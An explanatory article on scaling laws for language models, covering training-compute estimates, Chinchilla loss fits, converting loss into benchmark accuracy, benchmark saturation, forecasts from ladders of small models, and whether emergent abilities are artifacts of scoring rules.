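# Scaling Laws for Benchmark Performance and the Stitching of Benchmarks

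## Compute, loss and benchmark scores

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Developers train it by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its predictions are good, and models trained with more computation tend to do better on tests of knowledge, reasoning or programming. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's performance to its size or to the amount of computation or data used to train it. Researchers use scaling laws to estimate how well a model will perform before it is trained and to track progress in the field.

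More computation lowers a model's error at predicting text in a very regular way, and lower error raises its test scores, though much less regularly. Most tests stop being useful within a few years or even months, once the leading models all score near the maximum. Researchers have responded by putting many tests on one scale, a technique called benchmark stitching.

### Training compute

Training compute (F) is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. For language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

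F ≈ 6NT

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and T is the number of training tokens, the words and word fragments of the training text. The research institute Epoch AI explains the factor of 6 in *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of AI models. Running one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter, takes about four more.

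A current model shows the formula at work. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 688 billion parameters and about 8.2 trillion tokens of pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text. A.X K2 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that only some of its parameters, 33 billion, do any work on a given token. Only those count:

F ≈ 6 × (33 × 10⁹) × (8.2 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

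Using all 688 billion would give a figure 21 times too high. The formula also gives the number of training tokens when the compute and parameter count are known. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with 405 billion parameters, all of them active. Dividing that budget by 6N yields about 15.6 trillion tokens.

### Loss and its scaling law

Loss (L) measures how badly a model predicts the next token, or piece of text, so lower is better. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and L is the average over a large sample of text. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻², or about 14%, for the right token.

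Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95. They concluded that a developer with more compute should spend most of it on a larger model. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found instead that size and data should grow in equal proportion. Their 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, which was trained with the same compute on 300 billion tokens.

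Hoffmann and colleagues also proposed the formula that most later work starts from:

L = E + A/Nᵖ + B/T^q

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. Text is partly unpredictable, so no amount of compute brings the loss to zero. A/Nᵖ is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/T^q is the extra loss from its limited training. Researchers obtain all five constants by fitting the formula to finished training runs.

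The first published constants were off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from a plot in the original paper and found that its fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their own fit is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/T^0.3658

*Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* puts the best ratio at about 20 training tokens per parameter, which is the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla. The constants they originally published implied about 70.

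Suppose a developer raises compute tenfold at a time and splits each increase evenly, so that N and T both grow by a factor of √10, about 3.2. The corrected fit then gives these values, with Chinchilla in the second row:

| Compute F (FLOP) | Parameters N | Tokens T | Loss above the floor (L − E) | Loss L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²² | 22 billion | 0.44 trillion | 0.236 | 2.053 |
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.157 | 1.974 |
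| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.104 | 1.921 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.069 | 1.886 |

In each row the loss above the floor is about 0.66 times that in the row before. This ratio is constant because multiplying N by k multiplies A/Nᵖ by k⁻ᵖ, whatever the value of N, and the same goes for T. Every tenfold increase in compute therefore removes the same share, about a third, of the remaining loss above the floor. The absolute reductions shrink from about 0.08 at the first step to 0.035 at the third, while each step takes ten times as much compute as the last.

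Plotting L − E against compute with logarithmic scales on both axes gives points that fall nearly on a straight line. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the law as a local empirical model, since slopes can differ between experimental regimes. This caution also applies to the table, because every row extrapolates beyond the largest models used in the fit, which had about 16 billion parameters.

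Loss depends on both the amount of compute and how it is split between N and T. *ÜberWeb* (2026) lists Qwen3-8B at 36 trillion tokens and 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is about the same compute as A.X K2 but with 4,500 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the 20-to-1 rule minimises only the training loss for a fixed training budget, and that many developers deliberately go far past it because a small model is cheaper to run. On the corrected fit, 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion tokens give a loss of about 2.01. Using the same compute to train 120 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens would lower the loss to about 1.95, but the model would be 15 times as large.

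### Why loss does not give a test score

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, for years the most familiar one, consists of exam-like questions in 57 academic subjects, each with four answer options. Its chance floor, the score expected from random guessing, is therefore 25%. A benchmark's ceiling is the score a perfect model would get, which can be below 100% because some benchmarks have errors in their answer keys.

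Gopher and Chinchilla show that loss and benchmark scores are only loosely related, and that the loss formula cannot predict how score differences vary between tasks. The corrected fit puts their losses at 2.00 and 1.97. Hoffmann and colleagues reported that, despite this small difference, Chinchilla scored much higher on MMLU, with 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%. It did better in 51 MMLU subjects and worse in four. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, both models scored 81.8%.

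Loss is an imperfect guide to benchmark scores, partly because it is an average over all the tokens in a sample of text, few of which relate to a particular subject such as econometrics. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that two models can have the same average loss but different distributions of errors, which could reflect different abilities. The scoring rule also adds a threshold, since a model gets credit only if it gives the right option the highest probability. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 20% and a wrong one 40%. If training raises the right option to 35% and leaves the wrong one at 40%, the loss improves but the score stays the same. A little more training puts the right option ahead, and the model gets full credit for the question.

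According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), models with equal loss have similar abilities even when they differ in size or design, but only if the mix of training data is the same. Each task still has its own curve relating loss to score. These curves vary widely, and some flatten out or turn downwards. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment can completely change a curve's shape.

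### The logistic curve, and why extreme scores say little

When a score does rise steadily, it usually traces an S. It stays near the floor while the tasks are too hard, climbs, and levels off near the ceiling. Researchers commonly describe this with the logistic curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), stretched to fit between floor c and ceiling d:

score = c + (d − c) · σ(k(L₀ − L))

L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between its minimum and maximum, and k sets how steep the curve is. Other quantities, such as the logarithm of compute, can replace loss inside the brackets.

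The flat ends cause most of the practical difficulty. Take a test of 500 questions with a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100%, and write x for the model's position along the curve. Luck in the choice of questions gives a score s a standard error of √(s(1 − s)/n) on n questions. The slope of the curve is s(1 − s), so the standard error of x, worked backwards from the score, is 1/√(n·s(1 − s)):

| Position x | Expected score | Points gained if x rises by 1 | Standard error of x |
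|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8% | 2.9 | 0.34 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 23.1 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 7.2 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 1.1 | 0.34 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.2 | 0.90 |

An improvement that adds 23 points to the score in the middle of the curve adds a fifth of a point at x = 6. The score also gives a ten times less precise estimate of the model's position on the curve there.

An unknown ceiling also makes high scores harder to interpret. If 3% of the questions have faulty answer keys, the ceiling is about 97%, and a score of 96% corresponds to x ≈ 4.6. Someone who assumes a ceiling of 100% will calculate x ≈ 3.2 from the same score. At a score of 50%, the same mistake shifts x by only 0.06. Low scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to interpret because of chance. Guessing on 500 four-option questions gives an expected score of 25% with a standard error of about two percentage points, so a score of 27%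 is no evidence of ability.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from both ends of the scoring range. OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much better than GPT. OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older common-sense test.

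Saturation is the point at which leading models score so near the ceiling that a benchmark no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common it is in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. For each of 60 benchmarks, they compared the score gap between the best and fifth-best models with the gap that noise alone could produce. They rated saturation high or very high on 29 benchmarks because the leading models' scores were so close together. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were already saturated.

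The exact count should be read with caution because Akhtar and colleagues assumed much more noise than the size of the tests implies, treating 10,000 questions as if they were 100. When they dropped that assumption, the ranking of benchmarks barely changed, but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category. Their index also measures how closely the top models' scores cluster, whether those scores are high or low. They call a cluster at a low score stagnation, and a new kind of model can break it up.

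Human experts averaged 89.8% on MMLU, and several models have since passed 90%. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 had stopped reporting MMLU scores by August 2026.

### Two forecasting problems

To predict how its next model will perform, a developer uses its own smaller training runs. It knows N, T and L for each run, can hold the training data and model design fixed, and can train a few more small models if the curve is unclear. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) distinguishes two methods. Most developers use two-step prediction, where they first predict loss or a similar intermediate measure from compute, and then predict the benchmark score from that measure. In direct prediction, they fit the score to compute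 without an intermediate measure. Both methods extrapolate a single recipe to a larger scale.

Someone outside the companies who wants to predict the frontier, meaning the best models available in a year or two, has much less evidence. The main evidence is published scores from models that differ in data, design and training method. Loss is little help even when a developer publishes it, because it is averaged per token and companies split text into tokens differently. Llama 3's tokens hold an average of 3.94 characters of English, compared with 3.17 for Llama 2's, so a loss of 2 does not mean the same thing for both models.

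Compute is often secret as well. Outsiders can estimate it from the number of chips, their peak speed, the length of the training run and the share of peak speed achieved, which is typically 30–50% for large runs. For GPT-4, Epoch AI had to rely on secondhand reporting, and it classes its estimate among those that could be wrong by a factor of 31 in either direction, equivalent to one and a half rows of the loss table above. When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI sometimes infers compute from benchmark scores. It warns against using those estimates to study how scores depend on compute, because that would be circular.

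Many outside forecasts therefore leave out compute and extrapolate scores over time. In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters predicted on average that the best MMLU score would be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023. Chinchilla passed 63.4% in March 2022, fifteen months before the forecast date.

Developers use forecasts of the first kind to decide what to build. Lourie and colleagues note that small experiments can stand in for full-scale ones that would cost too much. Sam Bowman, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2023), adds that a team can ask for many millions of dollars with reasonable confidence that the resulting model will be worth having. Forecasts of the second kind help people who have to plan around models they do not control. Epoch AI, a nonprofit, publishes data and forecasts that the UK government and Stanford University's AI Index have cited. Some proposed regulations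 apply only to models above a fixed amount of training compute. Epoch AI expects the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP to grow from a few in 2025 to more than 200 by 2030, which could make a threshold at that level hard to administer within a few years.

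## Predicting a score from a developer's own smaller training runs

A developer can predict a planned model's score from a ladder, a series of much smaller models trained in the same way. Training a ladder can take as little as 1% of the compute of the final run. Researchers disagree about whether two-step or direct prediction from the ladder works better.

### Two-step prediction

In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to predict the benchmark scores of two open models from the OLMo 2 family, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and the other with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens. They trained a "ladder" of smaller models in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with the same basic design and data mix as the large models. They trained each size four times, on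 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. The 16 runs took 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP in total, less than 1% of the compute used to train the two target models.

The first step predicts a model's loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions, rather than the usual average loss over general text. Bhagia and colleagues give the model a question and measure how badly it predicts the text of the correct answer. For example, one question in HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, describes a woman trying to bathe a dog and asks what happens next. Only the words of the correct ending count towards the loss. They divide the loss by the answer's length in bytes to make it less dependent on how a model splits text into tokens. They then fit Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula, with separate constants for each benchmark.

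The second step converts this loss into an accuracy with a logistic curve. Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, fell close to the same curve as finished models, so Bhagia and colleagues could fit it to about 1,400 points instead of 16. They averaged neighbouring checkpoints to reduce noise and dropped the first tenth of each run. They also added an artificial point with zero loss and perfect accuracy, because the fit sometimes failed on noisy benchmarks without it.

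For MMLU the two fitted formulas are:

L = 0.45 + 38.07/N^0.23 + 100.09/T^0.24

accuracy = 0.26 + 0.74 · σ(4.83(0.62 − L))

For the 13-billion-parameter model, the first equation gives L ≈ 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.09 = 0.72, and the second converts that to an accuracy of about 54%. The model scored about 51.5%. The forecast by Bhagia and colleagues was only 0.3 points off, so most of the difference comes from rounding the published constants to two decimal places, since small changes in the exponents have a large effect over such a long extrapolation.

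### How the loss-to-accuracy curve behaves

An invented benchmark with rounder numbers makes the second step easier to follow. Suppose its questions have four options, its ceiling is 95%, and its curve is

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.70 · σ(10(1.0 − L))

| Loss L | Accuracy | Effect of an error of 0.02 in L |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 26% | 0.2 points |
| 1.2 | 33% | 1.5 points |
| 1.0 | 60% | 3.5 points |
| 0.9 | 76% | 2.8 points |
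| 0.8 | 87% | 1.5 points |
| 0.6 | 94% | 0.2 points |

A developer who predicts a loss of 0.90 will forecast an accuracy of 76%. If the loss turns out to be 0.92, the model will get about 73%. An error of 2% in the loss is small by the standards of this work, but it makes the accuracy forecast about three points too high.

A worse problem arises when all the small models have a loss of 1.4 or more. Their accuracy is then 26% or lower, barely above guessing. A second curve, with its midpoint at 0.8 instead of 1.0 and a gentler slope (k = 6.67), also gives 26% at L = 1.4, and at higher losses the two curves stay within about 0.2 points of each other. On a test of 1,000 questions the standard error is about 1.4 points, so the developer cannot tell which curve is right. But at a loss of 0.9, the first curve predicts 76% and the second 49%.

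Whether small models score above chance depends partly on the format of the test. Bhagia and colleagues used ranked classification, which calculates the loss of each option separately and counts the one with the lowest loss as the model's answer. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt instead lists all the options and the model has to name a letter. Models with fewer than several billion parameters mostly guess at random in this format, so Bhagia and colleagues could not use the ladder for the second step. They used early checkpoints of the two target models instead, and their MMLU forecasts were then within 0.4 points. But they needed checkpoints from the first half of the smaller model's training and the first quarter of the larger one's, and by then a developer has already spent much of the training budget.

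### Early forecasts and their errors

The best-known early forecasts are in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. It did this by fitting L = E + A/Fʳ to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. In the report's plot, GPT-4's actual final loss falls on the predicted curve.

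OpenAI also made a forecast for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. This forecast skipped the loss. For a group of problems, OpenAI fitted

−(average of ln(pass rate)) = A/Fʳ

where the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed. An average of logarithms is smoother than a benchmark score, but it is a different quantity. If a model solves one problem in 90% of its attempts and another in 10%, its average pass rate is 50%, while the average logarithm corresponds to a pass rate of 30%.

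OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest HumanEval problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It plotted only the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate, and reported that the forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. OpenAI published no error figures, so the forecasts' accuracy is hard to judge. GPT-4 scored 67% on HumanEval overall. By July 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet was at 92%, which left the benchmark little room to measure further progress.

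In *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-training and on Downstream Tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) first predicted a model's loss on C4, a large collection of web text, and then used that loss to predict the model's average error over 17 tasks rather than its score on each. They made these predictions for models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, and the fits took about 5% of the compute used to train those models. Averaging over many tasks reduces the noise from each one, but a developer who cares about a single benchmark learns little from the average.

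*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a two-step forecast of the largest Llama 3 model's score on one benchmark, ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Meta first predicted the model's loss from small runs that used between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP, which meant extrapolating to 3,800 times the compute of the largest run. For the second step, predicting the score from the loss, Meta added its older Llama 2 models. The largest of these had used about a fiftieth of Llama 3's compute, which left a much shorter stretch of the curve to extrapolate. The forecast was only slightly too low, but the score was fairly easy to predict. The finished model's reported score, 96.9%, is on the flat top of the curve, where even a large error in the loss has little effect on the predicted score.

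The model ladders gave a harder test because most of the scores were well below the ceiling. These are the errors of the full two-step forecasts:

| Benchmark | Error for the 7B model (points) | Error for the 13B model (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Social IQa | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 8.0 | 10.0 |
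| ARC-Challenge | 10.4 | 11.1 |
| Average | 3.8 | 4.2 |

These forecasts are accurate enough to guide decisions for half the benchmarks, but an error of ten points on ARC-Challenge could easily exceed the difference between two competing designs. Most of that error comes from the first step, where the fit predicted losses 7% to 9% too high.

Using the loss on C4 as the intermediate measure cut the ARC-Challenge error for the 7B model from 10.4 points to 0.9. It also lowered the average error across the eight benchmarks to about 2 points for the 7B model and a little over 3 for the 13B. Bhagia and colleagues still recommend the loss on correct answers, because it did better on MMLU and HellaSwag, which have by far the most questions, and because they suspect that C4 happens to resemble some of the other benchmarks. Either choice is easier to defend after seeing the results, but a developer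 making a real forecast has to choose beforehand.

Benchmarks whose losses jumped around between neighbouring checkpoints of the largest ladder model tended to have larger errors in the second step, so these jumps can serve as a warning sign in advance. The correlation was 0.82 for the 7B model, though over only ten benchmarks.

### Direct prediction

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple made the case for leaving out the loss in December 2025, in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. Their formula closely resembles the one OpenAI used for HumanEval:

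−ln Q = A/Fʳ

Q is the model's accuracy, rescaled so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. On a four-option test, where guessing scores 25% on average, a raw score of 70% becomes Q = (0.70 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.60. A and r are constants for each benchmark.

This formula also produces an S-shaped curve, with only two constants to fit. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies −ln Q by the same factor. If r is 0.2, the factor is 0.63, and a model that starts at Q = 10% goes to 23%, 40%, 56%, 69% and 79% with successive tenfold increases. The curve is steepest at Q = 37% when plotted against the logarithm of compute, whereas a logistic curve is steepest halfway up.

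Krajewski and colleagues trained 130 models, the largest with 17 billion parameters, on up to 350 billion tokens. The data was 75% web text, 15% code and 10% mathematics. The 12 benchmarks included science questions, common-sense tests, trivia, school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and programming (HumanEval and LBPP). To test the formula, the team fitted it to runs between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, all with 20 tokens per parameter, and predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger.

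The average error on the larger runs was 2.0 points. Errors on individual benchmarks ranged from 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K. The error on LBPP was 1.5 points, but this was 13% of the score because the models scored so low. A more flexible formula, which allows one bend in the curve, did better on some benchmarks, including HellaSwag and LBPP. Its average error was higher, at 2.5 points, probably because its extra constants could fit noise in the small runs.

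The basic formula assumes a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. For other ratios, Krajewski and colleagues replace the right-hand side with A/N^p + B/T^q, as in the formula for loss but without the floor E. They held out the largest runs and the ones with the most tokens per parameter, and the average error on these was 1.8 points. Without the floor, the formula predicts that accuracy approaches 100% as compute grows. That is wrong for any benchmark with faulty answer keys, so they also give a version with a lower ceiling.

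They then ran two-step fits on their own data. The direct formula had an average error of 1.5 points in this comparison. The two-step method had an error of 4.7 points with a logistic curve and 4.4 points with a straight line in the second step.

Bhagia and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion a year earlier. When they merged their two steps into one formula, the forecasts got worse on four of eight benchmarks, and they reported an average error of more than 30 points. On CommonsenseQA, the fitted formula did not depend on model size.

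These results conflict less than they seem to. The merged formula had seven constants fitted to only 16 finished runs, while Krajewski and colleagues fitted two constants to dozens of runs. The ladder also extrapolated much further. Its largest run used about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and its targets used 80 and 200 times as much, compared with at most 6.7 times in the Apple experiments. Direct prediction looks better when a developer can do many runs fairly close to the target at a fixed token-to-parameter ratio. Neither set of experiments shows how well the two-constant formula would predict a target 200 times larger than the largest run used to fit it.

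### How errors compound, and what the loss offers in return

In a two-step forecast, an error in the predicted loss passes through the second curve and comes out multiplied by its slope. Any error in the second curve is then added:

error in accuracy ≈ (slope of the curve) × (error in loss) + (error of the second fit)

On the invented benchmark, an error of 0.02 in the loss at L = 0.9 shifts the predicted score by about 3 points. If the second curve is off by another 2 points in the same direction, the forecast misses by 5. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, which can make a forecast look better than the fits behind it. Bhagia and colleagues tried WinoGrande, which they left out of their main results because it was too noisy. When the second step was given the 7B model's true loss, its accuracy prediction was off by 24% of the actual score. The full forecast, which used a predicted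 loss, was off by only 9%.

An intermediate measure that predicts accuracy well can still give poor forecasts if the second curve is steep, because a steep curve magnifies errors from the first step. The loss on correct answers leaves out the probability the model gives to wrong answers, although accuracy depends on both, so Bhagia and colleagues tried a measure that compares the correct option with all the others. Given the true value of this measure, the second step became more accurate on average. But the values lie very close together. On PIQA, a value of 0.69 corresponds to random guessing and 0.65 to an accuracy of 83%. For the 13B model, an error of 0.6% in the first step grew to 2.9% in the final forecast. On MMLU, the full forecast for the 7B model missed by 9.0 points, compared with 0.6 when they used the loss on correct answers.

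Predicting an intermediate loss has advantages that can outweigh these errors. The loss keeps falling smoothly while accuracy is still at chance, so small models provide some information about hard benchmarks. The developer can also use checkpoints to fit the second step, and can diagnose a bad forecast more easily. On ARC-Easy, for example, the first step missed the 7B model's loss by 13%, while the second step was off by only 4.5% when given the true loss, so the developer would know to work on the loss fit.

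Some developers use the loss alone for everyday decisions, without converting it to a score. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a ladder of models with 365 million to 36 billion active parameters. Microsoft tests each proposed change to the model's design or data at several sizes, because many improvements shrink or disappear as compute grows. It measures the loss on nearly 40 sets of text kept out of the training data, such as private code and commissioned solutions to mathematics problems, and combines the results into one figure in which code counts for half.

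Microsoft then expresses a change in loss as an efficiency gain, which is the compute the old design would need to reach the new design's loss, divided by the compute the new design used. A small drop in loss can correspond to a large gain. On the corrected Chinchilla fit, reducing the loss of a Chinchilla-sized run from 1.974 to 1.969 is a gain of about 1.2, so the old design would need about 20% more compute to reach the same loss.

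Microsoft AI gives several reasons for avoiding accuracy at this stage. Many current benchmarks require the model to write long answers, which is slow and expensive, and some need a second model to grade them. Trivial formatting details can also change the result. MATH, a set of competition problems, requires the final answer inside a particular typesetting command. In MBPP, a programming test, the prompt and the problem statements mark line breaks differently, and a model's reaction depends on what it saw in training. A loss is less sensitive to such details because the model always continues from the correct text, so one mistake does not ruin the whole answer. However, a loss on commissioned mathematics solutions cannot be compared with a competitor's score.

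### Context length and whole training runs

Two recent papers extend these formulas to other quantities. Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, add the length of the prompt, since a model often does better when the prompt includes worked examples. Their formula multiplies a term for compute by a term for n, the number of tokens in the prompt:

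score = [1 − exp(−a·Fʳ)] × [1 − exp(−b·nˢ)] × penalty

Both terms rise towards 1 and level off. Because they are multiplied, a weak model gains little from a long prompt. The penalty lowers the score to nearly zero when the prompt is longer than the model can handle.

Montgomery and colleagues fitted this formula to 12 versions of Llama 2 with 7 or 13 billion parameters and different prompt limits. On the data used for the fit, the average error was 1.0 point for arithmetic, 3.7 for common-sense questions and 0.7 for translation. They also tested the formula on five other models. Llama-2-70B, which comes from the same family and used about five times as much compute as the largest model in the fit, scored within about 3 points of the prediction on all three tasks. Models from other developers were less predictable. On common-sense questions, Gemma-2-2B scored 26 points higher than predicted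 and Gemma-2-27B scored 10 points lower. Compute varied by only a factor of two in the data used for the fit, so the poor predictions for models with different training data and designs are unsurprising.

Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, predict the loss throughout a training run as well as at the end. Loss falls quickly at first and then more slowly, in a pattern that also depends on how the developer adjusts the learning rate, the size of each update to the parameters. If developers set up small and large runs in the same way, the loss curves have the same shape after rescaling. Writing x for the fraction of training completed, the formula is

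L(x) = (1 − Φ(x)) · M + Φ(x) · (E + A/Fʳ)

Φ is the shared shape, which falls to 1 at the end of training, and M is a constant that aligns the curves. At x = 1, the formula reduces to the ordinary scaling law. A developer can use the formula partway through an expensive run to check whether the loss matches the prediction. Checkpoints also provide more data for estimating the constants, which would otherwise be fitted to the final losses alone.

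In one test, Bu and colleagues fitted runs of models with 1.2 to 4.2 billion parameters and predicted the whole loss curve of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 0.5%. They also applied the method to Microsoft's MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, 80 billion of them active, and used about 130 times the compute of the largest of the smaller runs. They used the smaller runs and the first three available checkpoints, all from the first 23% of training, to predict the loss at the other 92 checkpoints, with an average error of 0.34%. Their prediction of the final loss was within 0.3%, but Microsoft deserves most of the credit for that accuracy because Bu and colleagues took the end-point law from its published results.

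Bu and colleagues fitted similar curves to accuracy on HellaSwag, PIQA and other benchmarks. These fits look good, but the researchers report no prediction errors for accuracy on runs left out of the fit, so the evidence for forecasting is much stronger for loss than for scores.

### Conditions that the successful forecasts share

The successful forecasts used small models trained in nearly the same way as the large one. Bu and colleagues, who describe this most explicitly, keep the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed, use the same optimizer (the algorithm that updates the parameters), and lower the learning rate in a set proportion as runs get longer. They also recommend starting at about 2 billion parameters for runs with 20 tokens per parameter, because the shared curve is less reliable below that size.

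The data mix also has to stay the same. When Krajewski and colleagues trained a second set of models on C4 alone, the formula still fitted eight general benchmarks, but scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance because C4 contains too little of either. Constants fitted to one mix are therefore of little use for another, so a developer who changes the data has to train at least part of the ladder again.

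Prediction errors also tend to grow with the compute gap between the small runs and the target model. When Bhagia and colleagues cut the ladder's compute from 3.2% of the 7B model's to 0.1%, the MMLU error rose from 1.3% of the score to about 12%. Adding larger models to the ladder helped more than training the small ones for longer. The same ladder also gave larger errors for a 32B model trained with nearly 600 times the compute of the ladder's largest run. OpenAI's HumanEval forecast spanned a larger gap, a thousandfold, but it predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate on selected problems.

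Most of these forecasts also depend on small models scoring measurably above chance. OpenAI left out problems that its smaller models almost never solved. Krajewski and colleagues fitted only runs at least 5 points above chance, and found that extrapolation on each benchmark is reliable only above a minimum amount of compute. Bhagia and colleagues dropped two benchmarks because of noise. These choices are sensible, but they make the published errors smaller than a developer should expect on a new benchmark, which may be too hard for the small models or may not follow the curve.

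The forecasts are mostly for models straight after pretraining. Developers then train their models to follow instructions and reason through problems, and Krajewski and colleagues note that this later training can change benchmark accuracy in ways their formula does not cover.

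## Why some benchmark predictions fail

A forecast of a single benchmark score can be badly wrong even when the forecast of the loss is nearly perfect. Sometimes the scoring rule turns steady progress into a jump. In other cases the score depends on something the loss doesn't measure, or the task has no regular trend to extrapolate. Forecasts can also fail because small decisions about how to fit the curve change its predictions.

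### Apparent jumps

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of tasks on which smaller models did no better than guessing and larger ones did much better. It calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models don't, so extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. On a test of simple arithmetic, such as three-digit addition, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³ FLOP. On MMLU, models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did far better.

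Experts can misjudge why a benchmark score stays flat as models scale up. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meanings. Its developers thought the model's basic design might be responsible and suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that redesign. It was trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about eight times as much compute as GPT-3.

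Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring rule creates most of these jumps. Suppose an answer has n steps, the model is equally likely to get each one right, and its errors are independent. If only a fully correct answer earns credit, then

accuracy = (accuracy per step)ⁿ

For an answer with ten steps this gives:

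| Accuracy per step | Average number of wrong steps | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 41% | 5.9 | 0.01% |
| 64% | 3.6 | 1% |
| 80% | 2.0 | 11% |
| 90% | 1.0 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 97.5% | 0.25 | 78% |

The loss per step (the negative logarithm of the accuracy per step) roughly halves from each row to the next. If the loss follows a power law in compute with no floor, each halving requires multiplying compute by the same factor, so the rows are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale of compute. The number of wrong steps falls from the first row onwards, but the share of fully correct answers stays near zero for two rows and then climbs from 1% to 60% over the next three. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. With 100 questions, a model in the second row has a 31% chance of getting every one wrong, in which case it would look no better than the model in the first row.

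Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy jumped when the answers were four or five digits long. Performance improved smoothly when they scored the same answers by edit distance, the number of token changes needed to correct an answer. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models had been scoring slightly above chance.

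Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at the abilities that other researchers had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of these appeared under two scoring rules. One requires the output to match the right answer exactly, and the other gives credit only if the right option has the highest probability. The jumps in LaMDA's multiple-choice scores disappeared when they switched to the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones (1 for the right option and 0 for the others). They also produced jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

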